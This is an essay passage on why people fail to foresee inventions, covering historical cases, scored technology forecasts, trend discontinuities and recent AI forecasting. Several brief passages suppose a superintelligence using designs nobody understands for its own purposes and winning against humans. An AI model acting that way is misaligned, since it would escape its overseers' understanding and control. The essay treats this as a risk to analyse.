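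Researchers can make an AI system's results easier to understand by asking for them in a suitable form. Krenn's group now has an AI system write short computer programs that generate families of experiments. The University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* explains that physicists can read the program and see the idea its designs share. The Emory physicists got a readable answer because they gave each network one physical meaning.

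Researchers can also search for an explanation inside a trained model. In January 2026 the companies Goodfire and Prima Mente examined a model that detected Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in blood. They found that it relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments, which researchers had not previously used as a sign of the disease. A much simpler test based on those lengths then worked on a separate group of patients. But the method works only if the model uses something that people can recognise, and fragment length is a very simple biological measurement.

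Nobody has yet shown that an AI system has found anything that people could never understand, and specialists now at least partly understand most of the findings they have studied closely. They had time to study these findings, and in most cases a person had asked the original question. Adhikari's group spent months on one design, while a program can generate many more in that time. An AI system using such designs for its own purposes would not have to wait for anyone to work out how they functioned.

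## How historians explain the failure to foresee major inventions

Historians of technology have mostly documented cases in which people had a working machine in front of them and misjudged its future. This mistake differs from that of a 10th-century householder shown the blueprint of an air conditioner, who would have doubted that the machine could work.

The best-known account of this mistake is *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, a paper the Stanford economist Nathan Rosenberg wrote for a 1996 conference of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. Rosenberg was arguing against Joseph Schumpeter, who thought that the first successful version of an invention settles the big uncertainties and leaves everyone else to imitate it. Rosenberg replies that a prototype shows only that the invention can work. Nobody yet knows how good it will get, what people will use it for, or what else people must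 invent first. He thinks "ignorance" may be a better word than "uncertainty", because people at that stage cannot put even rough probabilities on the outcomes.

### The laser and the telephone company

A laser uses an effect called stimulated emission. When light of the right colour passes an atom holding extra energy, the atom can release that energy as more light, exactly in step with the first. If enough atoms in a material hold extra energy, a little light grows into a strong, narrow beam. Albert Einstein worked out the effect in 1916. In 1958, Charles Townes and Arthur Schawlow described how to build a device that used it, and Theodore Maiman got the first one working in 1960.

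Schawlow worked at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, and Townes was a consultant there. According to Nokia, which now owns Bell Labs, Townes wanted shorter wavelengths for spectroscopy, the study of matter through the light it absorbs and gives off. Rosenberg quotes Townes recalling that Bell's patent department at first refused to patent the idea, because light waves "had never been of any importance to communications". *Being Coherent*, a history of the laser, reports the refusal in the same words, so both accounts probably come from Townes.

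The refusal did not last long. According to a chronology by the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the two men filed for a patent on Bell's behalf in August 1958. EE World's *Today in engineering history* gives the patent's title as "masers and maser communication system" (a maser is a laser's microwave equivalent), so somebody at Bell had seen the connection to communication within months.

The lawyers' first answer was also more reasonable than it sounds. Fog and rain block a beam of light in the open air, and the glass fibres of the time absorbed nearly all the light that entered them. If a fibre loses a decibels per kilometre, the fraction of light left after L kilometres is

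10^(−aL/10).

Ordinary glass fibre in the early 1960s lost about 1,000 decibels per kilometre, so only one ten-billionth of the light remained after 100 metres. In 1970 researchers at Corning, a glass company, made a fibre that lost 17 decibels per kilometre, so 2 per cent of the light remained after a kilometre. Lasers were of little use to telephone companies before then. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 could carry 138 conversations at once, and the first one made of glass fibre, in 1988, could carry 40,000.

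### Why a working machine tells people so little

Rosenberg thinks inventions often depend on later ones, as the laser did. He gives several other reasons why people misjudge machines that already work.

New technologies usually start out crude. ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, contained about 18,000 vacuum tubes. If each tube lasted two years on average, one would fail roughly every hour. ENIAC's engineers reduced this to about one every two days by running the tubes well below their limits. Thomas Watson, Sr., the president of IBM, saw no large market for computers, and Rosenberg says Watson was not necessarily far wrong about computers of that kind. But Watson did not foresee how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable computers would become.

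People also tend to see a new technology as an addition to the one they already have. In the 1830s, people expected railways to bring traffic to the canals from places where nobody could dig a canal. Guglielmo Marconi expected radio to reach ships and other places that had no telegraph wires, with each message going to a single recipient. A future leader of the broadcasting industry could think of only one regular use for radio, Sunday sermons.

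Many inventors were solving a narrow problem and had no reason to look further. Thomas Newcomen built his steam engine to pump water out of mines, and for a long time people regarded it as a kind of pump. Willis Carrier likewise designed his first air conditioner in 1902 for a printing works in Brooklyn, where changes in humidity made the paper swell and shrink, so the colours did not line up. As late as 1956, Howard Aiken, who had built some of the earliest computers, said it would be an amazing coincidence if a machine for solving differential equations turned out to suit a department store's billing.

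Medicines are a slightly different case because people lacked facts about the body as well as imagination. Doctors had prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before they established that it reduces heart attacks. They first used beta blockers for two heart conditions and now prescribe them for more than 20 disorders. A drug can be widely used before anyone knows one of its most useful effects, which is a good reason to expect undiscovered regularities in familiar substances.

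Rosenberg calls his evidence "anecdotal", though he chose his cases to include many of the most important innovations of the 20th century. Luc Soete, an economist at the University of Limburg in the Netherlands who commented on the paper at the conference, suspected that historians become interested in a technology because its effects were unexpected. This could distort the record a great deal. If one invention in ten takes people by surprise, and historians are nine times as likely to write about the surprising ones, half of the inventions in their books will be surprises.

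Soete also noted that the uncertainty varies by field. Drug research depends heavily on trial and error, whereas chip designers had been making transistors smaller along a fairly predictable path for decades. This fits the earlier evidence that theory predicts the behavior of some materials better than that of living cells.

### An estimate that was too high by a factor of 37

Experts can also be wrong about whether a machine will ever be practical. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences expected a gas turbine engine for aircraft to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, when piston engines weighed only slightly over one. According to Rosenberg, the British were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower within a year.

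Rosenberg took these figures from a 1977 book on telecommunications, which cites a bulletin of the US Navy's Bureau of Ships, so they are less well sourced than most of his paper. But the committee was certainly too pessimistic. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany had both run jet engines before it met, and a German jet aircraft had flown in August 1939. Both governments kept the work secret.

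A gas turbine's performance is very sensitive to the quality of its parts, which may help explain how experts could be so wrong. Suppose that a perfect turbine would produce 200 horsepower and a perfect compressor would need 100. If each achieves only a fraction e of its ideal performance, the power left over is

200e − 100/e.

With e at 0.65, the result is −24, so the engine cannot keep itself turning. With e at 0.8, it is +35. An engineer who extrapolated from the poor compressors of earlier decades could easily have concluded that the engine was hopeless just before it became practical. Building one required better compressors and steel that stayed strong when hot, but no new law of nature.

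### Inventions that several people made at once

Rosenberg's cases make the course of technology look highly unpredictable, but other scholars have collected evidence that much of it is close to inevitable. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. It included calculus, the steamboat, the telephone and the discovery of Neptune, which John Couch Adams in England had predicted at about the same time as Le Verrier. They asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" (quoted in Kelly 2010).

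*Are Inventions Inevitable?* argues, according to AcaWiki's summary, that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions exist but unknowable in advance. The philosopher Karl Popper later offered a general argument for this combination of claims. Someone in 1850 could not have known that a light engine was the missing precondition for a flying machine, or how long it would take to develop one.

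Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, tried to measure how often more than one person pursues the same invention in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). He took about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970 and looked for other people who had attempted or described the same thing. He found them in 105 cases, or 55 per cent. In 72 cases, or 38 per cent, more than one person had succeeded or come close. The laser is another example. According to Physics Today's *Bell Labs and the ruby laser*, Gordon Gould, a graduate student at Columbia University, had written down similar ideas and won a lucrative patent after decades of litigation.

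Rates are far lower for ordinary research. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews studies suggesting that scientists have about a 2 or 3 per cent chance of losing a given project to somebody working on the same idea. Suppose a project takes a year and this chance, p, stays the same in every later year. If the scientist gives up the idea, the probability that nobody else publishes it within 20 years is

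(1 − p)²⁰,

which is 67 per cent for a p of 0.02 and 54 per cent for a p of 0.03. Clancy thinks that important ideas have better odds because more people are looking for them, which would explain most of the difference from Potter's figures. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Invention*, raises a related doubt about inevitability. If Charles Goodyear had not found out how to toughen rubber in 1839, somebody else might have, but a critic can still ask how soon.

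Clancy's figures suggest that people leave many discoveries unmade for decades even when they have everything they need. During the Cold War, American and Soviet mathematicians worked largely apart. When contact resumed, Persi Diaconis of Harvard asked a Soviet colleague for help with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, and found that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. A superintelligence that could pursue every promising idea at once would presumably make many of the discoveries that people have missed.

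Long delays of this kind seem less common among major inventions, at least in recent times. In 2026 Potter asked Claude to estimate when people could first have made each of the inventions on his list. According to (Roughly) Daily, which excerpts the results, Claude gave dates for 166 of them. In 64 per cent of cases even the earliest plausible date was no more than 50 years before the real one, and the gaps shrank over time. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) gives the aeroplane as an example. A light enough engine existed from about 1880, which made powered flight feasible in the late 1880s at the earliest, so the Wright brothers were only about 15 years late in 1903.

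Thirty of the inventions were exceptions that came more than a century late on average, and many of the longest delays were in medicine. General anaesthesia was one of these, perhaps because finding the right dose was so dangerous. The Japanese surgeon Hanaoka Seishu is said to have crippled his mother and blinded his wife while perfecting his anaesthetic. An AI model's guesses about what earlier people could have done are not strong evidence, particularly since the model was trained on text that describes which designs worked.

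Accidental discoveries are the hardest to explain with the theory that inventions are inevitable. Lemley agrees in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that two or more teams arrived at nearly all significant technologies at about the same time, but adds that the exceptions often came from a mistake or an accident in an experiment. Nobody can race to use a regularity that is completely unknown, so chance probably matters most in the cases that most resemble the air conditioner's blueprint.

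### Steam engines before thermodynamics

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, divides inventions into microinventions, which improve or adapt existing techniques, and macroinventions, which are radical new ideas without clear ancestors (Boston Fed, *Perpetual Uncertainty*, 1996). Aircraft wheels that fold away in flight are a microinvention. Designers in the 1930s spent about ten years comparing them with fixed wheels in streamlined covers, and a better rubber seal, which stopped the lifting mechanism from leaking, helped decide the choice in favor of folding wheels. The hot-air balloon of 1783 was a macroinvention, because earlier would-be aviators had mostly tried to imitate birds.

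Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 filled a cylinder with steam and then sprayed in cold water, which condensed the steam and left a partial vacuum. Air pressure, which Evangelista Torricelli had demonstrated in the 1640s, then pushed the piston down. Nobody needed to understand heat to build the engine. Sadi Carnot did not publish the first theory of heat engines until 1824, and Nelson notes that Carnot and his successors were largely trying to explain and improve an engine that people already had.

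Thermodynamics told engineers how much better an engine could get. The largest share of its heat that any engine can turn into work is

1 − T₂/T₁,

where T₁ is the temperature of the steam and T₂ that of the condenser, both measured from absolute zero. This is the same law that limits air conditioners. With steam at 100°C and a condenser at 40°C, the maximum is 16 per cent, and Newcomen's engine achieved less than 1 per cent. With steam at 500°C, the maximum rises to 60 per cent. Without the theory, an engineer could not have known that so much improvement was possible, or that the way to get it was to use hotter steam.

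In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), Mokyr calls the knowledge of why a technique works its epistemic base. This base can be so narrow that people know little more than that the technique works. They can then use the technique but have trouble improving it, fixing it or adapting it to new conditions, so progress tends to stall. Thompson's evolved circuit, which worked less well on another part of the same chip, had an extremely narrow base.

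Knowledge also reduces the number of experiments an inventor needs. Nelson borrows the chemist James Conant's measure of a field's "degree of empiricism", the extent to which people cannot predict the results of untried experiments. It was low for the contact process, a way of making sulphuric acid, because chemists could do much of the work on paper, but high for rubber, so Goodyear had to try one recipe after another.

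Science and invention influenced each other even in the 18th century. James Watt greatly improved Newcomen's engine by condensing the steam in a separate vessel, which avoided cooling and reheating the cylinder on every stroke. Nelson says the improvement came directly from the work of Watt's friend Joseph Black on the heat that water absorbs as it boils, but Watt later denied that Black's theory had given him the idea.

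In his comment on Rosenberg's paper, Mokyr compares inventions to mutations. Nobody can predict which will appear, and people only partly understand why some survive. But he thinks people can sometimes predict what will not survive, such as a 300-pound insect. Such predictions narrow the range of what is possible, he says, but do not show what will happen within it. The limits that thermodynamics and relativity place on a superintelligence are predictions of this type.

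### Technologies in use

In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), David Edgerton, a historian at King's College London, argues that most histories of technology focus on novelty and neglect the machines people actually used. Steam power, for example, was more important in 1900 than in 1800, though historians associate it with the earlier period. The German army took more than 600,000 horses into the Soviet Union in 1941, when aircraft and tanks had supposedly transformed warfare.

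Edgerton also thinks historians exaggerate the importance of famous inventions by comparing them with nothing, when they should compare each one with the best alternative people had. By this standard, an unknown law would make a superintelligence more dangerous only if it allowed something that familiar technology did not. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably agree, since they think a superintelligence could win without one.

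His criticism applies well to Rosenberg's cases, most of which took decades to affect many people. In 1910, about 30 years after the first power stations, only a quarter of American factories used electric power. But some inventions matter before they are common. The United States dropped two nuclear bombs on Japan less than seven years after the discovery of nuclear fission, and nuclear weapons changed world politics even while only one country had them.

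### Three ways to miss an invention

The mistakes in the cases above have very different causes. People may not know about the phenomenon an invention relies on. They may know about it but doubt that anyone could put it to use. Or they may have a working device and not see what it is for.

Only ignorance of the phenomenon closely matches strong cognitive uncontainability, in which people would not expect a strategy to work even if they saw it. In 1960, nobody could doubt that the laser worked, because it was running in Maiman's laboratory. Most of Rosenberg's examples also involve inventions that people could see working, so they are weak evidence that a superintelligence would use unknown laws, and better evidence that people would struggle to list everything it could do with known ones.

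Doubt about whether a discovery can be put to use is harder to judge, because the doubters may have good reasons. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected a source of power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He was judging the method he knew, firing protons at nuclei. Most of the protons missed, so the experiments used far more energy than they released.

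Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read a newspaper report of the speech and soon thought of a way round the problem. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before. It has no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction could spread by itself. Starting from one neutron, if each leads on average to k others, the number after n rounds is

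N = kⁿ.

If k is below one, the reaction dies out. If k is 2, 80 rounds produce about 10²⁴ neutrons, enough to split every atom in half a kilogram of uranium.

Szilard applied for a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 without knowing which element would sustain one, and beryllium was one of his early guesses. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons split uranium, the reaction that made his idea possible, and a reactor was running in Chicago four years later. H. G. Wells, who knew even less than Szilard, had described atomic bombs in a novel in 1914. People can therefore sometimes foresee what a technology will do without knowing the phenomenon it will use.

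Before X-rays were discovered, people had everything they needed to use them except the knowledge that they existed. Two men in Philadelphia accidentally took an X-ray photograph in 1890, five years before Röntgen's discovery, but put it aside because they could not explain it. Doctors were using X-rays within months of Röntgen's publication.

The history of penicillin involved both ignorance and doubt. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould was killing his bacteria, but the substance it made was unstable and hard to purify. In his 1929 paper he recommended it particularly as a laboratory aid for isolating certain microbes. In 1940 Howard Florey's team at Oxford gave eight mice a deadly infection and treated four of them with penicillin. By the next morning only the four treated mice were alive. Doctors used the drug for years before biochemists worked out that it stops bacteria from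 building cell walls, which human cells do not have.

The transistor, the tiny switch in every computer chip, depends on the quantum mechanics of electrons in solids. Potter notes that Julius Lilienfeld patented a similar device in 1926 but almost certainly could not have built a working one with the materials then available. Bell Labs made a working transistor in December 1947 and announced it the following year. The *New York Times* reported the news in its regular radio column and, by Rosenberg's account, suggested only one use for it, better hearing aids.

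The table sorts eight inventions by what people mainly missed. The last column shows whether anyone knew the regularity behind each invention 30 years before it first worked.

| Invention | First worked | What people mainly missed | Regularity known 30 years earlier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | 1712 | What it was for | Yes (air pressure, 1640s) |
| X-ray photography | 1895 | The phenomenon | No |
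| Radio | 1895 | What it was for | Barely (Maxwell's theory, 1865) |
| Jet engine | Late 1930s | That it could be practical | Yes |
| Penicillin as a drug | 1940 | The phenomenon, then that it could be practical | No |
| Nuclear reactor | 1942 | The phenomenon, and that it could be practical | No |
| Transistor | 1947 | What it was for | No (quantum mechanics, 1925) |
| Laser | 1960 | What it was for | Yes (stimulated emission, 1916) |

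Four of the eight inventions depended on knowledge that nobody had a generation earlier. X-rays, reactors and transistors depended on new fundamental physics, namely the electron, the forces inside the nucleus, and quantum mechanics. Penicillin depended on a higher-level regularity, the fact that a certain mould kills certain bacteria. Radio is a borderline fifth case, because James Clerk Maxwell published his theory of electromagnetic waves exactly 30 years before Marconi's first experiments, but Heinrich Hertz did not produce the waves until the late 1880s.

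How an invention is classified depends on the date of the forecast. The table lists the transistor as a device whose purpose people missed, which is true of 1948, but a physicist who saw its design in 1917 would have had no theory to explain why it should work. Over a long enough period, nearly every invention relies on a phenomenon that was unknown at the start, which is why the comparison between the 10th and 20th centuries is so striking. Over 10 or 20 years, people probably more often fail to foresee an invention because they doubt it is practical or don't see a use for it.

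Eight hand-picked inventions are very weak evidence of how often unknown laws matter. Even in a random sample of major inventions, four out of eight would be compatible with a true share between about 16 and 84 per cent. These eight are not a random sample, since they are all famous and successful, and several appear in books and papers because they surprised people. The list leaves out inventions that went roughly as expected, which scored forecasts would include.

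It also leaves out reported phenomena that turned out not to exist. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced the discovery of N-rays, and dozens of other scientists reported seeing them too. The next year an American visitor, Robert Wood, secretly removed an essential part of the apparatus during a demonstration, and Blondlot still reported seeing the rays. Someone who believed every report of a new ray would have accepted N-rays along with Röntgen's X-rays, which were real.

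Potter's larger sample is a better guide, although it still covers only successful inventions and relies on Claude's judgement. In it, missing technology held inventions back far more often than missing science did. For example, the jet engine was delayed by a lack of suitable compressors and steel, whereas the transistor required a theory of electrons in solids. Potter adds that anyone who removed enough technical obstacles would eventually reach a scientific one.

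The three inventions in the table that needed new fundamental physics all depend on discoveries made between 1895 and 1938. Someone projecting the trend forward from 1950 would have expected several more such inventions by now. Carroll cannot name a discovery in fundamental physics since 1947 that has led to a technology. If he is right about the everyday regime, future surprises are more likely to resemble penicillin, which needed no new fundamental physics, than the nuclear reactor.

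## How accurate technology forecasts have been

People retell old forecasts mostly because they failed badly, so famous mistakes cannot show how often forecasters are right. To measure that, researchers have to collect a whole set of forecasts, including the dull ones, and check each against what happened. The few who have done this usually find that a little under half came true.

### Forecasts scored as a set

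The historian George Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions Americans made in those years with what later happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to coming true. Technical training helped only weakly, if at all, and expertise in the technology being predicted made no difference. People who expected things to stay the same were right about as often as people who expected change. All of these forecasters did significantly worse at predicting a technology's effects on society than the technology itself, which fits Rosenberg's cases of working machines whose uses nobody foresaw.

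In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, of the Hudson Institute, published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked a panel of technologists and futurists to judge the list. In the panel's view, fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time. The forecasts about computers and communication were about 80 per cent correct, and those in other fields were much less accurate.

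In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay (1998) describes some of Kahn and Wiener's failed forecasts, such as personal flying platforms and travel between planets. He also finds a large gap in their successful ones. Kahn and Wiener expected people to use terminals connected to a huge central computer, and did not foresee that computers would become small and cheap enough for everyone to own one. A forecast can therefore count as correct even if it leaves out the most important development.

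Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether nine features of a forecast affected its accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon had statistically significant effects. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than those based on opinion, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. Forecasts about computers and robots were the most accurate, but Fye and colleagues could not explain why from their data. Steady trends in computing may be part of the reason. A technology that relies on an undiscovered effect has no earlier measurements to extrapolate, so the quantitative methods that work best elsewhere are poorly suited to forecasting it.

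In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky reports on a study he commissioned from the consultancy Arb Research. He chose the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they had thought seriously about the future but their fame did not depend on being right. Arb searched only their non-fiction, covering about a third of it in 475 files, and scored hundreds of predictions. The table covers those made at least 30 years ahead.

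| Writer | Right | Wrong | Unclear | Share right, without the unclear ones | Difficult predictions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 1 of 17 |

Arb graded the difficulty of each prediction from 1, for something people generally knew already, to 5, for a prediction with no trend to go on. Predictions graded 4 or 5 count as "difficult". In 1964 Asimov made the impressive prediction that by 2014 people would read documents and books on the screens of their telephones, but he also wrongly expected cars to travel a foot or two above the ground.

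Karnofsky thinks these results are respectable for casual guesses by professional entertainers. The three writers got 25 of their 62 difficult predictions right, or 40 per cent, compared with 44 per cent of all their predictions. The gap is surprisingly small, but accuracy depended heavily on the writer, and Heinlein was right only once in 17 predictions.

### How the scoring affects the result

These percentages are uncertain. Asimov's score would be 35 per cent if his 14 unclear predictions all counted as wrong, and 56 per cent if they all counted as right. Most of the predictions in Arb's collection also had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions.

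Some forecasts are too vague to score. New Space Economy's *BryceTech forecasting retrospective analysis and what it says about predicting technology* (2026) describes a related study that required each forecast to name a technology, an event and a time. "Robotics will become more important" fails this test because almost any later development would confirm it. Excluding such forecasts is sensible, but the resulting score covers only people who were willing to be precise.

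Graders disagree even about forecasts that look precise. Admirers of the inventor Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86 per cent accuracy, based on a list of his predictions on Wikipedia. The software engineer Dan Luu graded the same list and got 7 per cent. Heinlein predicted that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft over a continent. Arb at first marked this as correct, apparently because aeroplanes have autopilots, but agreed to change the verdict to unclear after a reader objected.

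Hindsight also affects the graders. Gavin Leech, who worked on the scoring for Arb, recalls often smirking at a claim and then realising it had come true under another name. A grader who misses the new name marks a correct prediction as wrong. Knowing how things turned out can also lead a grader to read a success into a loose phrase, or to rate a bold prediction as easy because the result now seems obvious.

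The choice of forecasters matters at least as much. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and those with enough clear predictions to grade scored 10 per cent or less. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 per cent, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions. Anyone can score 100 per cent by predicting only near-certain events, so a hit rate means little without some measure of difficulty.

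Forecasters' confidence can be judged separately from their accuracy. According to Karnofsky, his colleague Luke Muehlhauser took Kahn and Wiener's "very likely" to mean a probability of 90 to 95 per cent. At that confidence, at least 90 of their 100 innovations should have arrived, but only about 45 did. Their confidence would have matched the results if they had said "about even odds" instead.

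### The 1937 report

All these studies measure the share of forecasts that came true. Someone worried about unknown technology needs to know the share of important developments that anybody forecast, which can be very different. If forecasters predict ten important inventions, and those ten appear along with 90 others, all of their forecasts came true but they forecast only 10 per cent of the important inventions.

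In July 1937 the US government published *Technological Trends and National Policy*, a 450,000-word study. William Ogburn, the sociologist who had helped compile the list of simultaneous inventions, directed the study. President Roosevelt took it with him on a weekend cruise, according to Time's *Whither Technology?*

The report named 13 inventions that were likely to have large social effects: the mechanical cotton picker, air conditioning, plastics, the photoelectric cell, artificial fibres, synthetic rubber, prefabricated houses, television, the fax, the car trailer, petrol made from coal, aircraft that climb steeply, and growing crops in trays of liquid. At least the first six and television became very important, so the report had a better hit rate than most of the scored collections. However, all 13 already existed in some form. Ogburn's team was judging which of them would spread,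 and forecasters cannot use that method to predict an invention whose basic principle nobody has found.

Critics usually say that the report missed nuclear energy, antibiotics, jet aircraft, radar and the electronic computer. Clarke proposed a useful way to sort such omissions in two chapters on failed prophecy in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) reprints the second of these chapters.

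Clarke calls it a failure of nerve when a forecaster has the relevant facts but refuses to accept the conclusion. His example is the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who thought in 1888 that astronomy was nearly finished and later claimed to have proved that flying machines were impossible, although the basic facts of flight were already in print. A failure of imagination occurs when the vital facts are still undiscovered and the forecaster does not allow for the possibility that they exist. The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that nobody would ever learn what the stars were made of. Like the person with the air conditioner's blueprint, he lacked knowledge that nobody had yet discovered. About 25 years later, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed how to identify chemical elements from the lines in a spectrum, and astronomers could apply the method to starlight.

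Only one of the 1937 omissions, nuclear energy, clearly depended on an undiscovered fact. Hahn and Strassmann split uranium 17 months after the report appeared. Whittle had already patented his jet engine in 1930 and first ran one in April 1937. Radio engineers knew that aircraft reflect radio waves, and several governments were secretly building radar. Telephone exchanges already used the electrical switches that would go into early computers. Fleming had published his paper on penicillin in 1929. In December 1936, doctors had treated Roosevelt's son with Prontosil, one of the first drugs to work against bacteria throughout the body.

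"Failure of nerve" does not quite describe the other four, though. Newcomb considered flight and rejected it. Ogburn's contributors could not have known about secret radar work, and they may never have thought about computers. Clarke's two categories leave out forecasters who have not heard the relevant fact. This is probably the most common case, and a superintelligence able to read everything would have this problem much less.

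A forecaster can sometimes avoid a failure of imagination by reasoning from a law that is already known. Mental Floss' *Winston Churchill's 1932 Predictions for 50 Years Hence* quotes Churchill's claim that if the hydrogen in a pound of water combined to form helium, the energy would drive a 1,000-horsepower engine for a year. This is easy to check. A pound of water contains about 0.051 kilograms of hydrogen, and fusion turns 0.71 per cent of that mass into energy:

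E = 0.0071 × 0.051 × (3×10⁸)² ≈ 3.3×10¹³ joules.

A 1,000-horsepower engine uses about 2.4×10¹³ joules in a year, so Churchill's figure was, if anything, slightly low. Physicists had weighed hydrogen and helium atoms precisely enough to know that the energy was there, but nobody knew how to release it. Churchill was right to expect nuclear energy, but he could not have described the first reactors and bombs, which got their energy from splitting uranium rather than fusing hydrogen. Nobody had yet observed uranium splitting in 1932.

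### Jumps ahead of the trend

Researchers can also measure surprise without looking at forecasts, by asking how far each new record departed from the earlier trend. AI Impacts did this to learn whether AI might advance suddenly. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated until 2020, defines a discontinuity as progress far above what extrapolation would have suggested, and measures it in years of earlier progress. If a record rises from x₀ to x₁ over t years, and had been rising by r a year, the size of the jump is

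(x₁ − x₀)/r − t.

Suppose a record had been rising by two units a year, and it then climbs from 600 to 800 in five years. At the earlier rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years.

The copper-oxide superconductors are a real case. According to AI Impacts, the highest temperature at which any material superconducts had been rising by 0.41 kelvins a year. The ceramic that Bednorz and Müller found in 1986 reached about 35 kelvins, and the one discovered the next year reached 93:

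(93 − 35)/0.41 − 1 ≈ 140 years.

The record then rose by about 5.7 kelvins a year for a time. Forecasts based on the earlier trend, or on the theory that seemed to rule out such temperatures, would have been wrong.

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, produced by 63 events. Many of these jumps were from trends too irregular to trust. Ten events produced a jump of more than a century from a clear trend: an Egyptian pyramid, the steamship *Great Eastern*, two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, a German long-range gun, the intercontinental missile, nuclear weapons and the 1987 superconductor.

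Only the last two were closely tied to new basic science. Engineers produced the other eight with known physics, and an attentive observer could have expected at least one of them. Katja Grace explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) that a missile has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to coast across the Atlantic, so the first one was bound to beat every aeroplane by a wide margin. New science does not always produce a jump. AI Impacts found none in American deaths from syphilis when penicillin arrived, partly because doctors already had an effective, if very unpleasant, drug.

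The size of a jump depends heavily on the curve that researchers fit to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which puts it some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and on a curve that allows for this, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

The sample is also skewed, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. It found a large, clear jump in 32 per cent of them and treats that figure as an upper limit. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere made a separate list of 50 technologies and counted 12 with big jumps. He guessed that a stricter check would leave about four, or 8 per cent.

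Counts like these let people estimate how many surprises to expect without knowing what they will be. AI Impacts' trends averaged one large, clear jump per 1,000 years of data. At that rate, 100 separate trends would have about two such jumps over the next 20 years, though nobody could tell in advance which trends would have them. The true rate is probably lower for ordinary trends, and this estimate comes from a period when people did all the research.

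### Forecasts of AI progress since 2025

Recent forecasts about AI avoid many of the problems of the older collections because they often give a number and a date. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of them in October. Superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did somewhat better. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but Todd thinks anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

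Todd's own forecasts were among the bolder ones but still too low. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it passed that by July. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have much effect on employment or the size of the economy.

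He gives two reasons for his mistakes. First, AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he often assumed a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, he had treated a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a test as a gain of two points rather than a doubling, and another doubling might take a model from 10 to 20 per cent.

An error in a growth rate can shift a forecast by decades. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looks back at Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which estimated how much computation human-level AI would need and how fast the supply was growing. Most of its controversial assumptions held up, but its central date, in the 2050s, now looks about 20 years too late. Such a forecast calculates the waiting time by dividing the remaining distance by the yearly growth, so assuming half the true growth rate turns a 15-year wait into a 30-year one.

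A different sample of AI forecasts gives the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest" public predictions. By August 2026 it had settled five of its 12, and four had failed because AI progressed more slowly than predicted. One of the four was Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five famous predictions are a tiny sample, and people probably remember them because they were extreme. Todd's evidence is better because it includes large surveys and panels, though he also chose which forecasts to discuss.

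AI systems are now very good forecasters. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a leading forecasting tournament, in September 2026, and others came second and fifth. The questions were about events in the following months, such as whether a government would restrict data centres. Organisers have to write each question in advance, so they can ask when a record will be broken but not about an effect that nobody has thought of.

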